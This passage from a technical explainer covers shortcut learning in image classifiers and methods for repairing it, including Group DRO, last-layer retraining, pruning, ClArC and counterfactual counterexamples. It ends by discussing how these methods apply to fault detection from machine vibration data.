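SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the margins by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected the maps by hand. An engineer could create a similar cue by padding short vibration recordings with zeros, if recordings of one fault tend to be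 shorter than those of other faults.

### Scoring each group separately

After identifying a cue, researchers can group the data by label and cue and calculate the accuracy for each group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds for this purpose. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, with about 95% of the birds in the training data on the expected background. A network trained in the usual way was 97.3% accurate on average, but only 60.0% accurate on its worst group.

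The table shows how both figures can be true. The group sizes are those in Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, arranged so that waterbirds on land are the smallest group, as Sagawa and colleagues describe. The example assumes that this is also the worst group, and the other three accuracies are invented:

| Group | Images | Share of images | Accuracy |
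|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |
| All images | 4,795 | 100% | 97.3% |

If the network got every waterbird on land wrong, its average accuracy would fall by only another 0.7 percentage points. Researchers therefore report the worst-group accuracy, here 60%, or the average group accuracy, here 86%, which counts every group equally.

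### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a group with 1.2% of the images has little influence. Sagawa and colleagues instead lower the loss of whichever group is doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. It needs a group label for every training image:

1. Give each group a weight, with all weights equal at first.
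2. Take a training image and calculate its loss.
3. Multiply the weight of its group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to lower the loss on this image, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

With two groups, a step size of 0.1 and losses of 2 and 0.1, one update for each group moves the weights from 50% each to about 55% and 45%. The harder group's weight keeps growing until the network improves on that group.

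With the usual training settings, this raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. On a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the cue was gender, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The networks had memorised nearly all their training images, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the weights made little difference.

A strong penalty on large network weights prevents such memorising. With this penalty, accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds reached 84.6% under worst-group training but fell to 21.3% under ordinary training, which fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy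 to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Simply drawing images from each group equally often achieves much of this. In a separate comparison with more tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with worst-group training. But on a language task, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while worst-group training did 11 points better.

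### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can learn the right features and still give the wrong answers. Their network, trained on Waterbirds-style data, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. The same change raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained without any birds on the unexpected background from 38.4% to 94.0%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but they gave the background too much weight.

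The remedy, called deep feature reweighting, changes only those weights:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Collect a small set with equally many images from each group, preferably images that the network has not trained on.
4. Train a new last layer on this set by logistic regression.

This procedure is almost the same as site prediction in the medical studies, except that the new layer predicts the original label instead of the hospital. It needs group labels only for the small balanced set.

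The method works only if the earlier layers have kept the useful features. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle accurately. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They selected features from all layers instead, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

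### Pruning the parts that carry the cue

A company that buys a trained model may have neither the training data nor any example of the cue. It might test a horse classifier on its own photographs, which have no tags, and find that the model classifies them correctly and the relevance maps highlight the horses. The model could still classify a photograph of a cat as a horse if the photograph had a copyright tag.

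Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, weaken whatever the company's own data don't use. For each internal unit, they calculate the average of its squared activation a over the clean data and multiply the unit's output by

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

where λ sets the strength of the pruning. Suppose λ is 0.01. A unit that responds to horses, with an average squared activation of 1, keeps 99% of its output. A unit that responds to tags, with an average of 0.0001, keeps about 1%. A single unit often responds to both horses and tags, so a second version applies the same rule to combinations of units found by principal component analysis.

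The method needs no group labels and no pictures of the tag. Linhardt and colleagues report that it made image and text models rely much less on hidden cues. But the method can't distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature that is missing from the clean data.

If some examples of the cue are available, an engineer can remove it more selectively. One method, P-ClArC, finds the direction v in the network's internal features that separates pictures with the cue from pictures of the same class without it. If v has length 1 and z is the average of the features without the cue, the method replaces the features a with

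a − v (v · (a − z))

Every picture then has the same value along v, so the later layers can't use the cue. A related method, RR-ClArC, instead retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output changes along v. Both methods need group labels for some of the data and can damage the model if v also contains part of the real sign.

### Generating counterexamples

Another approach is to create the missing examples. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, presented an extended version of such a method in October 2025. They call it counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD:

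1. Take a picture and use an image generator to change it slightly, until the classifier gives a different answer.
2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person or another model, whether the picture really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, add the altered picture to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose a classifier recognises smiles by a dark watermark. The generator may change the classifier's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening the watermark on a serious face. The teacher rejects the change, and the image is added to the training data, which previously lacked serious faces with dark watermarks. The method needs no group labels, and nobody has to name the cue in advance.

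Bender and colleagues tested it on five collections. In the first four they used 1,000 images, and the cue matched the label in 98% of them. The scores are average group accuracies:

| Collection | Task | Misleading cue | Before | Counterexamples | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
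| Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in tissue images | Colouring that differs between two hospitals | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Follicles | Growth stage of a rat's ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

The method also worked when the cue matched the label in every image, which left some groups empty. Worst-group training and last-layer retraining can't be used in that case because they need examples from every group.

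The results depend on the teacher and the generator. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the misleading correlation, which a real user would not have. On an easier version of Squares, a person was also an effective teacher, as was an automatic check of which part of the picture had changed, but with random answers the classifier did no better than chance. Only one of the four generators improved the classifier on all three collections in that test. The other three did not improve it on Camelyon17.

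### The 2026 comparison

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on the same five collections. They made two versions of each collection except Follicles. In one version, both classes had a rare group with 1% of the images, and in the other only one class did. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a rare group had eight training and two validation images. For each data set, they trained a small network from scratch and started every repair from it.

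The table averages their published scores over the nine data sets, with correct group labels for the methods that need them:

| Repair | Group labels needed | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Data sets where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | For a balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Worst-group training | For all the data | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
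| Projection (P-ClArC) | For some of the data | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| Gradient penalty (RR-ClArC) | For some of the data | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| Counterexamples (CFKD) | None, but needs a teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

This isn't independent confirmation of the October results. Delzer and Bender both worked on the counterexample method, and its scores are identical in the two papers on the data sets they share. The method's teacher had also been trained on balanced data, which the other repairs didn't have. The comparison did not include Linhardt and colleagues' pruning.

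Each repair did badly under some conditions. Last-layer retraining usually had only 32 images, which the network had normally memorised already, so there was almost no loss left to correct. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using new images for this step, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. Last-layer retraining came second on Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images. Small groups also hurt worst-group training, as did starting with a network that had memorised them.

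The counterexample method left average group accuracy unchanged on one version of Camelyon17, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason, because only an expert can judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic. The method also required the most computation.

Choosing settings was a problem for all methods that used group scores, especially the gradient penalty, which has many settings. When both classes have a rare group, the validation set contains only four images from such groups. A model that guesses on these images gets all four right one time in 16, so about six of 100 such models would look perfect. A plant with two validation recordings of a rare fault would have the same difficulty.

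Getting the group labels is another obstacle. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, but even after much manual work it gave usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. It did well when the cue was the brightness of the background but failed completely when the cue was gender. On one version of Camelyon17, it separated the few images with a black bar from the rest instead of grouping images by hospital. Wrong labels can make a repair harmful. With SpRAy's labels, the gradient penalty lowered the average group accuracy on Follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%.

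### Larger and self-supervised models

Large models that have learned from broad data can still use shortcuts. The deep network ignored the copyright tag, which is encouraging, but it used the blue margins around aeroplanes. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks had also learned from ImageNet before they came to rely on the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

Bender and colleagues tested UNI, a large model for tissue images, on the Camelyon17 data. They either kept UNI fixed and trained only a final layer, or fine-tuned UNI as well. These are the average group accuracies:

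| Model | No repair | Last-layer retraining | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| UNI, kept fixed | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% |

UNI did much better than the unrepaired small network, but the repaired small network did best. Fine-tuning UNI on the biased data lowered its score, perhaps because it gave the model another chance to learn the shortcut. Bender and colleagues don't report how well UNI does after training on balanced data, so some of its errors may be unrelated to the hospital.

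They also cite other studies that found shortcuts in self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data, and conclude that neither larger models nor self-supervised training solves the problem. Their own results support this for one model and one kind of image. Some of the wider evidence shows only that large models encode differences between scanners and laboratories, and the medical studies found that a model can encode such information without using it to make a diagnosis.

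### From photographs to sensor data

Group labels are much easier to get in a plant than in a photograph collection. The control system usually records speed and load, and maintenance records show which component was in the machine. An engineer can therefore calculate the share of faults caught at each speed without making new measurements. The convolutional network tested on the Paderborn data caught 95.6% of real faults at the familiar speed and 58.1% at the lower one. If only 5% of the faults occurred at the lower speed, it would catch 93.7% overall, and this average would hide the problem, as the average does for Waterbirds.

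Repairing the model is harder, because some faults are rare. Four health states at four speeds make 16 groups. If the smallest group has five recordings, a balanced set for last-layer retraining has 80 recordings, five from each group. If a fault has never occurred at one of the speeds, that group is empty, and neither last-layer retraining nor worst-group training can balance it. Dividing the groups further by three loads makes 48 groups and leaves more of them empty.

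Individual bearings cause a more basic problem. In the Case Western Reserve data, each damaged bearing has the same fault in every recording, so most combinations of bearing and health state are missing. Worst-group training would make the model fit every training bearing, but the model can already do that by recognising each one. The plant would need recordings of the same bearing before and after damage, as in the Ottawa collection, and more bearings with each fault.

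Pruning could suit a plant that buys a classifier and whose own recordings are mostly of healthy machines, provided it also has at least a few recordings of every fault it wants the classifier to keep recognising. Recordings of healthy machines would barely activate the units that respond to faults, so pruning based on those alone would weaken these units along with any shortcut.

Generated recordings can fill empty groups. Li and colleagues did this for the Tennessee Eastman plant by mapping each fault from one operating mode to another. The counterexample method would instead alter a recording until the classifier changed its answer, then ask an engineer whether the fault was still there. For a bearing, the engineer could check whether the envelope spectrum still had peaks at the fault frequency and its multiples. Software could do this check, but the simple rule used on the Paderborn data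 missed about a quarter of the real faults at 1,500 revolutions a minute. Software that made as many mistakes would add wrongly labelled recordings to the training data. Delzer and Bender's comparison covers only images with two classes and one known cue, so it can't show how much such errors would matter for vibration data.
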